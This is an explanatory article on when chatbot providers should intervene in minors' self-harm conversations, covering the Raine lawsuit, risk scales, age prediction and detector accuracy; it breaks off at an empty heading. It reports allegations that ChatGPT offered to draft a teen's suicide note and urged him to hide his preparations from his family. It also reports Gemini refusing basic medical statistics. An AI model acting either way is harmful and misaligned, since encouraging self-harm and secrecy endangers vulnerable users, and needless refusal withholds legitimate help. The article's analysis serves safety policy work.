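# When chatbot providers should intervene in conversations about self-harm with minors

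## What intervention means and why its timing is disputed

Teens talk to chatbots about suicide and self-harm, and chatbot providers have to decide how to respond. Intervention means anything a provider does because a conversation suggests that the user may be in danger. It can range from asking a question in the next reply to calling an ambulance or the police. A provider that acts sooner is more likely to reach a young person before they attempt suicide, but it has weaker evidence and will more often alarm or expose someone who was never at risk. The death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, in April 2025 has put an unusual amount of detail about this tradeoff on the public record.

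### The death of Adam Raine

The fullest account comes from his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on 26 August 2025. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) gives their side of the case, which OpenAI disputes.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and history homework. By late autumn he was telling it about his loneliness and anxiety, and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and dog died. In December he wrote that he never acted on intrusive thoughts but found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and that many anxious people "find solace in imagining an 'escape hatch'". His parents believe that message should have set off every safety protocol the company had. At that time, OpenAI's moderation system, which estimates the probability that each message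 or image falls into categories such as self-harm, was flagging two or three of his messages a week.

The parents allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT answered his questions about methods, sometimes with a crisis resource. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it. That month he uploaded photographs of injuries from a suicide attempt, and the system recognised the injuries but continued the conversation. On 4 April he sent photographs of fresh self-inflicted wounds. Five days before his death he wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT answered that he did not owe them his survival and offered to draft a suicide note. In another exchange he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his preparations and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep them to the chat. On 11 April, hours before he died, he uploaded a photograph of the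 preparations, which the moderation system scored at 0% for self-harm risk.

The parents' lawyers count 377 messages that the system flagged for self-harm content. It scored 181 of them above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. By April it was flagging more than 20 messages a week. The lawyers also count 213 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages and 1,275 in ChatGPT's, and they say the chatbot's memory feature had stored his age.

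More than half of the flags carried a score of 50% or less, so a rule that waited for high confidence in a single message would have missed most of them, while a weekly count would have shown the rise from two or three flags to more than twenty. The flags were also a small share of his chats. In the later *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, the family put his use at more than 300 chats a day by April, which would mean that roughly one in a hundred was flagged.

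Adam's parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him. His parents learned what he had been writing only when they searched his devices after his death. They point out that ChatGPT would break off when a user asked for copyrighted text, and that it had refused to make Adam an image of a public figure. In their amended complaint, they say that ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm when it was released in 2022, that OpenAI told it in May 2024 to offer "a space for users to feel heard" instead and not to leave the conversation, and that the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025.

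OpenAI first responded on the day of the suit. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*, quote the company offering condolences and admitting that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become "less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI filed its formal answer in November. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy and said a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. According to OpenAI, Adam had told the chatbot of recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, and had written that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and they ignored him. The company also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argued that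 the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that "require more context", and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing and objected that it blamed Adam for using the product in the way it was programmed to act.

The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide in account data that the family's lawyers supplied, according to the Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own Life*. The gap between 74 and "more than 100" may be due to what each side counted, since a suggestion to talk to a relative is not quite a warning against suicide. On either count, the mildest intervention happened dozens of times, and the dispute is about whether and when the provider should have gone further.

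California courts are handling the case alongside similar ones, which numbered 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### How clinicians grade the risk

"Suicidal" covers a wide range of states, and much of the disagreement about timing comes from people having different parts of that range in mind. Clinicians commonly sort these states with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a short structured interview that Kelly Posner and colleagues described in a 2011 paper. It has five levels for suicidal thoughts and a separate section for suicidal behaviour.

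| Step | What the person reports |
|---|---|
| 1. Wish to be dead (passive ideation) | Wishing to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up |
| 2. Active ideation, non-specific | Thoughts of killing oneself, with no method in mind |
| 3. Active ideation with a method | Having thought of a way, without intending to act |
| 4. Active ideation with some intent | Some wish to act on the thoughts, without a worked-out plan |
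| 5. Active ideation with intent and a plan | A worked-out way of doing it, and a wish to carry it out |
| Behaviour | Preparations, an attempt that the person or someone else broke off, or a completed attempt to end one's life, whether or not it caused injury |

The important distinction is between steps 3 and 4. A teen who has thought of a method but has no wish to use it needs attention and probably care, while a teen with intent may need someone physically with them that night. Recent behaviour counts as high risk even if the person now denies any intent.

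Non-suicidal self-injury, deliberately hurting oneself without wanting to die, is separate from these steps. People often do it to relieve or control a painful feeling. The same wound can result from self-injury or a suicide attempt, so the clinician has to ask whether the person wanted, even partly, to die. Self-injury still needs a response because it is harmful in itself and people who injure themselves are more likely than others to attempt suicide later. But a provider that treats every mention of it as a suicide attempt in progress will send the wrong kind of help.

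Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) build on the same clinical work in *SAFE-Teen*, which tests 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with teens. They distinguish ideation, intent, preparation, attempt and non-suicidal self-injury, and they expect a chatbot to respond differently when new information changes which of these applies to the teen.

The scale is hard to apply to a chat log because a clinician places somebody on it by asking questions, while an automated detector has only what the user happened to write. A teen who writes "I'm done" may be at step 5 or may be finishing an essay. Adam Raine's message of December 2024, in which he drew comfort from the possibility of suicide while saying he would not act, belongs somewhere near the bottom of the scale, but nobody could have placed it more exactly without asking a follow-up question. The photographs he sent in March were easier to place.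 If the parents' account is right, the system had by then recognised the results of an attempt, which belongs in the behaviour row.

### From a question to an emergency call

Providers can respond in roughly five ways. These differ in how much evidence they require and, above all, in who finds out about the conversation.

The mildest intervention is a response within the chat. The chatbot asks how the user is, asks directly about suicidal thoughts, or shows a crisis line such as 988, which people in the United States can call or text at any hour. No one else is notified. Early intervention here means responding in the same turn as the first sign, including passive ideation, because an unnecessary question takes the user a few seconds to answer and the answer may supply information the detector lacks. But this step leaves any further action to the young person. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician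 at Brown University who has studied how chatbots handle questions about suicide, told O'Brien and Ortutay that chatbots for the most part "put it right back on the person".

A provider can also change what the chatbot will do, by having it refuse a request, such as one for information about methods, or by passing the conversation to a different model. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it now moves sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Early intervention here means acting before the harmful reply reaches the screen, because a refusal one turn later comes too late. But refusing more and sooner also has drawbacks. Mehrotra warned against the lawyerly rule of answering nothing that contains the word suicide, and his co-author Ryan McBain thought Google's Gemini might have "gone overboard" when it declined even basic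 medical statistics. The instruction to stay in the conversation, which the Raines attack, is therefore not unreasonable in itself, since a frightened teen may need the chatbot to stay. The more serious allegation is that ChatGPT stayed and helped with the planning, and that no stronger step followed.

In human review, a person working for the provider reads the flagged conversation and judges how serious it is. The user loses some privacy even if the reviewer decides to do nothing. A review is early if it can still affect the outcome. Reviewing the conversation the next morning may be soon enough for a teen with passive suicidal thoughts, but a delay of even several hours could make the review useless for a teen with intent and a plan.

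A parent alert tells a parent that their child may be at risk. It generally depends on an account that the teen and parent have agreed to link. ChatGPT had no such alerts when Adam Raine was using it. Claims Journal noted that OpenAI announced them after his parents sued. An alert does the most good before intent hardens, while a parent still has days to talk with the teen, find a clinician and make the home safer. That argues for sending it at step 2 or 3. But Mock and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents often fear that telling a provider anything will lead to a call to their parents. A teen who expects an alert at the first dark remark may stop making such remarks where anyone can respond, and some teens live with the adult they are afraid of. Other teens want an adult to know. Adam's parents say he wrote that he hoped someone would find out and stop him.

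The strongest intervention is a call to emergency services. The provider needs to know where the user is, and the call brings strangers, sometimes police, into the home. No one proposes it for passive ideation. It suits an attempt that is under way or about to begin, when intervening early means acting within minutes. Doctors already have a similar duty to intervene. Mehrotra said he must step in when a patient is at high risk, even if that means putting "a hold on their civil liberties", and that society has decided to accept this. He observed that chatbots have no such responsibility.

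People who argue about timing in these cases often confuse two meanings of "early". A provider can act at a low threshold, meaning a low level of estimated risk, or with a short detection delay, meaning few turns or little time between the first sign of risk and the flag. An emergency call needs a high threshold and almost no delay. A crisis line can have a low threshold as well as a short delay, because showing it unnecessarily does little harm. Much of the criticism of OpenAI in the Raine case concerns delay. According to Raine's parents, the evidence had passed any reasonable threshold for human review by March, weeks before he died. Whether anyone should have contacted the family in December is a much harder question, and it concerns the threshold.

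Acting early also requires the system to detect early signs, which tend to be indirect. Mock and colleagues found that chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect suicide risk in 52% of the simulated conversations where it came up. Telling the chatbots that the user was a teen and that they should put safety first did not change that rate.

### How many conversations are at stake

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). In a similar RAND survey a year earlier, the share was 13.1%. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) puts the 2026 share at about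 8.2 million people, of whom 42.8% asked at least monthly and 5.8% daily or almost daily. That is about 3.5 million people asking at least monthly and nearly half a million asking almost every day.

HealthDay (2026) reported that 63% of those in the same survey who had sought such advice had told no one. For many young people, then, the provider may be the only party able to notice that something is wrong. However, the survey does not measure self-harm. It includes advice sought for problems as minor as feeling nervous before an exam, and its sample extends to age 21, so it includes young adults whose parents have no claim to an alert.

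In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The second definition is wider because it includes implicit signs and ideation without intent, so the two percentages can't be converted into each other. Both depend on OpenAI's own detection methods, and the company cautioned that with events this rare, a small change in measurement can change the numbers substantially.

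The rarity of risky cases also affects how well any detector can do. A detector's sensitivity is the share of risky cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of all cases that are risky. A single "accuracy" figure doesn't separate these three. The Raines quote OpenAI's documentation for the claim that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But if one message in 2,000 shows signs of risk, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.95% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that a system that catches a useful share of the dangerous conversations will also flag some safe ones.

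None of OpenAI's estimates separates teens from adults. The share among teens could well be higher. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) notes that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year. But depression is not the same as having a suicide plan, and teens may use ChatGPT for different things than adults do, so a figure based mostly on adults gives only a rough idea of the order of magnitude for teens. To count teens separately, the provider would need to know which users are minors.

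## Recognising that the user is a minor

To respond differently to a suicidal 15-year-old and a suicidal adult, a provider has to know which users are minors. ChatGPT has had a separate version for teens since August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's system estimates that they are under 18. Parents can also link their account to their teen's if both parent and teen opt in, as Ortutay reported in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (2026).

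The chatbot treats a teen who arrives by none of these routes as an adult. It may still show them a crisis line, but the teen limits on self-harm content don't apply and no parent gets an alert. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is poor at working out which users are teens and so can't shield them from adult material.

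A provider can ask users how old they are, infer it from their behaviour, or check a face or an identity document.

### Asking for a birth date

The simplest method is to ask for the user's date of birth at sign-up. The provider can then classify every user immediately, so a teen who answers truthfully has the protections from the first message. However, this method does not check whether the date is true, so a teen who prefers the adult version can give a false one.

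According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult who mistypes their birth year can see their age category in the settings but can't correct their date of birth there. They have to prove their age instead, and not every account offers that option.

### Predicting age from behaviour

OpenAI began estimating users' ages on 20 January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the signals its model uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page adds the general topics the user talks about. Someone who signed up as a 25-year-old but asks about middle-school homework every weekday afternoon may therefore be given the teen version. Biometric Update, a trade publication, grouped the method with the one YouTube uses to infer its viewers' ages.

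Most of these signals take time to build up. In Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an age prediction can take up to two weeks, and said that users get some added content protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than in the teen version. In January, the company had promised to "default to a safer experience" whenever it had incomplete information or was not confident about someone's age. OpenAI repeated the promise in May in *The Brazilian Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents* (2026). It clearly has incomplete information about the user of a new account, yet for up to two weeks that user gets only part of the safer experience.

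How much the delay matters depends on the teen. Adam Raine used ChatGPT for about seven months, so a two-week wait would have ended well before the messages his parents find most alarming. But a teen who opens an account on a bad night to talk about suicide could go through the whole crisis before the system reaches a decision.

When a new prediction moves an existing account into the teen version, the account stays active and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult can appeal at any time through Persona, an outside company that checks identities for OpenAI.

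### Checking a face or a document

Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. If the user uploads a document, Persona reads the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. Once it confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT lifts the teen protections, which may take "a short time". The check is therefore faster than a prediction.

According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, a user whose age is still in doubt after a failed check can be left with the teen protections. After too many failures, the user has to contact support. For most users, an unresolved appeal means a more restricted chatbot. In Italy, where OpenAI requires verification to comply with the law, it can deactivate the account of a user who misses the deadline.

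A selfie without an identity document gives only an estimate of the user's age, and many 17-year-olds look 19. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes a warning that "a teen who confirms as an adult moves out of teen mode entirely". Such a mistake is hard to correct, because once a user has verified, OpenAI stops running the behavioural age prediction that might have detected it later.

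### A week of posing as a teen

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether ChatGPT notices teens who have registered as adults (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). Over a week, testers used adult accounts to send roughly 1,000 prompts about the start of puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teen version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT referred to this age in its replies, at one point remarking that "at 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing", but the accounts stayed in the adult category.

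OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and doesn't simply accept the age a user states. Commenting on the institute's testing as a whole, it said the results don't accurately reflect how its teen safeguards work in practice.

The two descriptions are compatible. The testers stopped after seven days and OpenAI allows itself fourteen, so some of the accounts might have switched in the second week. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* concludes that teens who register as adults "may never get" the teen version, but a week of testing can't support that conclusion. The testers may also have looked like adults in other ways. For instance, if they worked office hours, their accounts were active when most 13-year-olds are in class. On the institute's independence, ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026)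 noted that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. That funding makes it unlikely to invent faults in ChatGPT.

The test does establish that a user can explicitly tell ChatGPT their age and the system can still treat them as an adult for days. Few parents would expect that after reading OpenAI's August announcement, which promised the teen version to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17. The promise evidently covers an age given at sign-up but not one given in conversation.

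OpenAI has reason to be cautious when a user says they are 13, because parents type questions on behalf of their children, novelists write in the voice of a 13-year-old, and families share accounts. It could still apply the teen protections from that turn on and use the prediction model to classify the account later. An adult mistaken for a teen would have a more careful chatbot for a while, but under the present rule a 13-year-old may discuss self-harm for a week or more without the full teen protections. Fowler goes further and says OpenAI should identify teens much faster or require better age checks before it lets anyone in.

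### How often the prediction is wrong

OpenAI launched the teen version without saying how accurately its age prediction had performed in testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. The only error rate on record comes from The Wall Street Journal's reporting on OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations for adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the Journal found that the system had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI responded that its model performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the advisers had argued in January that minors would inevitably find ways around the protections.

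Around 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. This estimate is rough because the error rate dates from before the teen version existed and may have improved, and because it is unclear whether the rate covers all minors or only those who hadn't given their true age.

Losses at this step compound those at later steps. Suppose a provider recognises 88% of its teenage users, and a risk detector that runs only on teen accounts catches 80% of the dangerous conversations there. About 70% of the teens in danger would then get the response designed for them. The real share could be lower, because a teen who is hiding distress from their parents may also be more inclined to hide their age.

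The opposite error, taking adults for minors, has no published rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teen version, but complaints don't show how common the problem is. The number of adults affected is probably large. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, of whom some 900 million would be adults, so each percentage point of this error would restrict about nine million people. At 5% it would restrict 45 million, and a third of the accounts in the teen version would belong to adults. OpenAI can reduce either error by accepting more of the other. Its stated policy of choosing the safer option in doubtful cases should mean more misplaced adults and fewer missed teens, but nobody outside the company can tell how far it has shifted the balance.

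### Keeping minors out altogether

A provider could also bar minors from its product. Character.AI, whose users talk with customisable artificial characters, did this with its main feature after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that it would remove "open-ended" chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025. The company first limited these chats to two hours a day, according to MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025), and then reduced the limit in stages. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the ban as in force from 25 November. Teens could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

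Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised the decision. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to do the same with ChatGPT until it can show that its protections work. Excluding minors is appealing because it doesn't depend on detecting danger in time. A teen without access to a chatbot can't spend months confiding in it or get a harmful answer from it.

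One objection concerns teens who already depend on the product. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that Halpern, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley, worried that some might harm themselves when Character.AI cut them off. She asked California to issue a public service announcement. The company replied that it had consulted experts in teen online safety, announced the change widely to give users time to adjust, and given them lists of other forums and mental health resources. Halpern's concern is mainly about the transition, and a gradual one partly addresses it.

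Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, objects that teens will use AI either way, and that the alternative to a teen version is a less safe one. This objection would remain after any transition. Her company wants teenage users, but the point has some force. Most of the young people in the RAND survey who had turned to a chatbot for emotional advice had told no one, and excluding them may remove the only place where they mention a problem. Exclusion also gives teens a stronger motive to lie about their age. A 15-year-old who enters a true birth date in ChatGPT gets a somewhat restricted chatbot, while one who does so on Character.AI can't have the conversation at all.

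Providers that exclude minors still have to recognise them. Character.AI had to introduce its own age model, which uses the type of characters a user chooses to talk to, along with other data, according to TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25* adds that the company combines this model with outside services such as Persona. A minor whom these checks miss can still use a product that its maker considers unfit for minors.

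The case for exclusion is stronger for Character.AI than for ChatGPT. Character.AI could remove long conversations with artificial companions and still offer teens its creative tools. In ChatGPT, homework help and a conversation about suicide happen in the same text box, so an age limit of 18 would remove both. It would also affect many more people. In the institute's 2026 survey, 40% of Americans aged 9 to 17 mentioned using ChatGPT, far more than named any other chatbot.

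### What age checks cost everyone else

Age prediction has to examine adults as well as minors. OpenAI analyses when people use ChatGPT and what they talk about to find the roughly one in ten users who are under 18. Proton, which sells a rival chatbot, objects that users of any age may have to give up more information about their identity and behaviour.

Adults can avoid this by verifying their age, if their account allows it, because OpenAI then stops predicting it. To do so, they show Persona their face or a document. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age, and Persona deletes the images within seven days. Even so, some of the adults in TechRadar's report considered the appeal an invasion of privacy. Biometric Update criticised OpenAI for presenting the process as fast and simple without plainly calling it biometrics or facial recognition. Biometric Update also lists Roblox,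 Substack and Reddit as Persona customers, so a breach at Persona could expose users of several services.

Requiring everyone to show their face or a document at sign-up would close the two-week gap, but on the figures above, about nine adults would have to prove their age for every minor the check identified. Some people, adults included, tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because they don't have to identify themselves, and having to do so might turn them away. A provider could spare most adults by checking only the accounts whose age its model flags as doubtful, although it would still have to analyse everyone's behaviour to find those accounts.

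## Detecting risk in a single message

A provider's system can detect risk as early as the first message that hints at danger. Suppose a 17-year-old writes, "My brother can have my room soon, he's always wanted it." The teen may be leaving for college, or may not expect to be alive much longer. To decide whether to flag the message, the provider needs a written definition of risk, a classifier that scores messages against it, and a cut-off score for flagging them. Some providers add a slower model that checks each flag before the system acts on it.

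### What counts as risk

General-purpose safety filters mostly look for a topic, so any mention of self-harm can trigger them. *MindGuard*, a paper by the digital health company Sword Health about its own detector, argues that such filters treat a past suicide attempt like a present intention. The company worked with psychologists to define three categories: risk of self-harm, risk of harm to others, and safe. "Safe" covers anything a clinician would handle by just continuing the conversation, including grief, old trauma, and passive suicidal ideation if the person also has strong protective factors, such as people they rely on.

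For *CRADLE Bench*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians label Reddit posts, and they counted passive ideation as a crisis. They draw the line between passive and active ideation higher than most clinicians do, between steps 3 and 4 of the Columbia scale, so someone who has thought of a method but doesn't intend to use it still counts as passive. Posts about other people don't count, so a teen asking how to help a suicidal friend would get the label "no crisis". In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) sort each message into one of six types of crisis or none, so a message mentioning both suicidal thoughts and self-injury has to go under one of the two.

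The definition of risk therefore partly determines when a provider intervenes. The CRADLE rule could flag Adam Raine's message of December 2024, while Sword Health's could classify it as safe. A provider that wants its chatbot to respond to passive ideation can't use a detector trained to classify some of it as safe.

### Score, cut-off and second check

A trained classifier is a program whose internal numbers have been adjusted on thousands of labelled examples so that its outputs match the labels. Many classifiers first convert the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then use it to compute a score, typically between 0 and 1. The message about the brother's room contains no word that suggests danger, but its embedding may be similar to those of other messages in which people gave away their belongings.

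The provider then picks a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more risky messages but also flags more safe ones, so two detectors can be compared only if they catch the same share of risky messages or flag the same share of safe ones. Sword Health gave each detector the earlier turns of each conversation and set it to catch 90% of the risky messages in a test set. At that setting, Sword Health's larger model wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe messages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a much bigger model, flagged 8.4%, and the smallest version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 71.3%. The test used Sword Health's own definition of risk, which gave its model an advantage, but a detector with Llama Guard's error rate would be useless under any definition.

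*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at Sword Health, describes a classifier of this kind with a second check. The researchers tuned the small, fast classifier to miss as little as possible. GPT-5 then compares each flagged message with a written policy and can overrule the flag. The policy excludes figures of speech, exaggeration, academic discussion, and accounts of past events with no sign of present danger. A teen who writes that maths will be the death of them, or who needs help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, should therefore get an ordinary answer. When a remark is indirect or expresses hopelessness, the policy calls for a clarifying question before any decision to escalate, which is probably the right outcome for the message about the brother's room.

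Areias and colleagues measured what the check adds on two public datasets. On Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA's set of prompts for testing safety filters, the classifier alone wrongly flagged 10% of harmless messages. With the check, this fell to 1.6%, while the share of risky messages caught fell only from 89% to 88%. The check helped much less on CRADLE Bench, where it cut false flags from 7.5% to 5.9%. Those posts come from mental health forums on Reddit and probably contain few jokes or homework questions for the check to remove.

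The real cases it misses may matter more with teens than these tests suggest. A song lyric or poem about dying can be an English assignment or the closest a teen comes to telling anyone, or both.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

The oldest kind of detector is a list of words. It is fast and cheap to run, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. But a word list alone would flag "this homework is killing me" and miss the message about the room.

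Better word lists can perform as well as some language models. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American counselling service where 76% of users are under 25. One method used a clinician-checked list of words and phrases for 49 suicide risk factors, and learned how much weight to give each factor from 4,000 labelled conversations. Each method's score was how often it ranked a conversation about a given issue above one about something else, so guessing would score 0.5. The clinicians' list scored 0.86 on average, compared with 0.82 for both a general-purpose psychological word list and Google's small Gemma 7B language model. On Reddit posts, the clinicians' list scored 0.93, slightly ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.91.

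These averages cover many issues, from bullying to grief, and the methods analyzed whole conversations or posts. Telling a conversation about suicide from one about bullying is also easier than telling a suicidal message from a dark joke. Still, the comparison shows that a carefully made list can be a good first filter, especially for a provider that can't afford to run a large model on every message.

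A general language model can judge risk without training examples. The provider writes the definition of risk into the model's instructions and can change it the same day. Byun and colleagues tested 15 models this way on 600 posts. The models had to decide whether a post was risky, name the type of crisis, and say whether it was current or past, which is harder than deciding on risk alone. Claude 4 Sonnet got every label right on 82.2% of posts, GPT-5 on 81.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 78.2%. A majority vote among the three reached 84.5%. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

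Judges of this kind sometimes fail to return a verdict. Gemini gave no answer for 14 of the 600 posts because its own content filter blocked them. A judge's verdict can also change when it evaluates the same text again. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran a language model four times on each of 10,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. The model flagged 576 conversations at least once, but it flagged 318 of those in only one or two of the four runs.

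It is unclear whether extra training beats using a bigger general model. Byun and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on about 4,200 labelled posts, which raised its score from 72.8% to 77.8%, but Claude and GPT-5 still scored higher without such training. Sword Health's small classifier, however, beat a model thirty times its size. A plausible reason is that Sword Health's definition of risk differs more from what general models learn by default, so extra training helped more.

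### How accurate the detectors are

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared a filter from the health company Verily with moderation tools from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Most of the researchers work at Verily. They tested the tools on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crisis messages, and 794 messages from Aegis 2.0. The table shows their results alongside those of Areias and colleagues.

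| Detector | Test text | Sensitivity | Specificity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 1,800 simulated messages | 0.99 | 0.99 | Nelson and colleagues |
| OpenAI moderation | 1,800 simulated messages | 0.42 | 0.999 | Nelson and colleagues |
| NVIDIA guardrail | 1,800 simulated messages | 0.76 | 0.76 | Nelson and colleagues |
| Verily filter | 794 Aegis messages | 0.98 | 0.86 | Nelson and colleagues |
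| OpenAI moderation | 794 Aegis messages | 0.88 | 0.90 | Nelson and colleagues |
| NVIDIA guardrail | 794 Aegis messages | 0.91 | 0.89 | Nelson and colleagues |
| Classifier with second check | Subset of Aegis | 0.88 | 0.98 | Areias and colleagues |
| Classifier with second check | Subset of CRADLE Bench | 0.88 | 0.94 | Areias and colleagues |

The sensitivity of OpenAI's tool was only 0.42 partly because the simulated crises cover eight types, including psychosis and neglect, and the tool isn't meant to detect all of them. Its sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.92 depending on the type. It caught 88% of the Aegis messages, which concern suicide and self-harm.

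Verily's near-perfect score is also less impressive because the harmless half of the simulated messages dealt with matters such as appointments, insurance and lab results, which are easy to distinguish from suicide threats. On Aegis, the same filter wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless messages.

On Aegis, the Verily filter misses about 2% of risky messages and wrongly flags 14% of harmless ones, while the detector from Areias and colleagues misses 12% and wrongly flags about 2%. Verily's filter is the better choice if a flag only leads the chatbot to ask how the user is. If a flag sends the conversation to a human reviewer, wrongly flagging 14% of harmless messages would be unmanageable, especially because real risk is so rare among ordinary messages. However, the two teams didn't test on identical messages, and the confidence intervals of Areias and colleagues suggest that each of their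 subsets contained only one or two hundred risky texts.

Results from real use are similar. The chatbot Ash also pairs a fast classifier with a slower language model. Its maker, Slingshot AI, employs several of the researchers on the Stamatis study. In 20,000 conversations, counted by conversation rather than by message, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-injury that this detector had missed. It had caught 456 of the conversations flagged by the researchers' separate judge model. Even if all 456 were genuine, the detector found at most 85% of the confirmed and presumed cases. Ash still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases, so a chatbot can respond well even when its detector misses the risk. However, a parent alert that depended on the detector would not have gone out in those cases.

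### Indirect statements, slang and other languages

Teens don't always express suicidal thoughts in words a detector has learned to flag. "You won't need to save me a seat next term" could be a sign of suicidal thoughts, or it could come from someone who is changing schools. "I've stopped making plans for summer lol" could be about money, or it could be a serious remark that the "lol" made easier to send. "I'm dead" sounds alarming but usually means that something was funny. In each case the meaning depends on facts outside the message.

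Detectors are less accurate on indirect and coded language. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a small open-source classifier from Mila, a Canadian AI institute. The classifier was almost perfect on 1,200 synthetic examples but caught about 89% of a smaller set of indirect and coded messages written by people. Chatbots' own replies to indirect signs of risk were worse, failing about half the time in Mock and colleagues' tests.

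Nelson and colleagues' results are more encouraging on this point. About 80 of their 900 crisis messages were ambiguous, and their filter missed only nine of the 900, so it caught at least 71 of the ambiguous ones, or 89%. But language models wrote those messages, and another language model may recognise their hints more easily than a 14-year-old's.

Slang is a further problem because it changes quickly. A classifier learns expressions from labelled examples, and by the time a company has collected and labelled new ones, teens may be using different expressions. General language models are trained on far more informal writing, but their training data also ends at some date.

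The evidence for languages other than English is thin. Nelson and colleagues used only English messages. They expect language models to transfer well to other languages but haven't tested this. Translation also wouldn't remove cultural differences. Low and colleagues warn that a model that works on Western social media may misread people who, because of their culture, express distress through physical complaints. For example, a teen who writes about stomach aches every night might be expressing distress or might just have stomach aches.

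### How far clinicians agree on the labels

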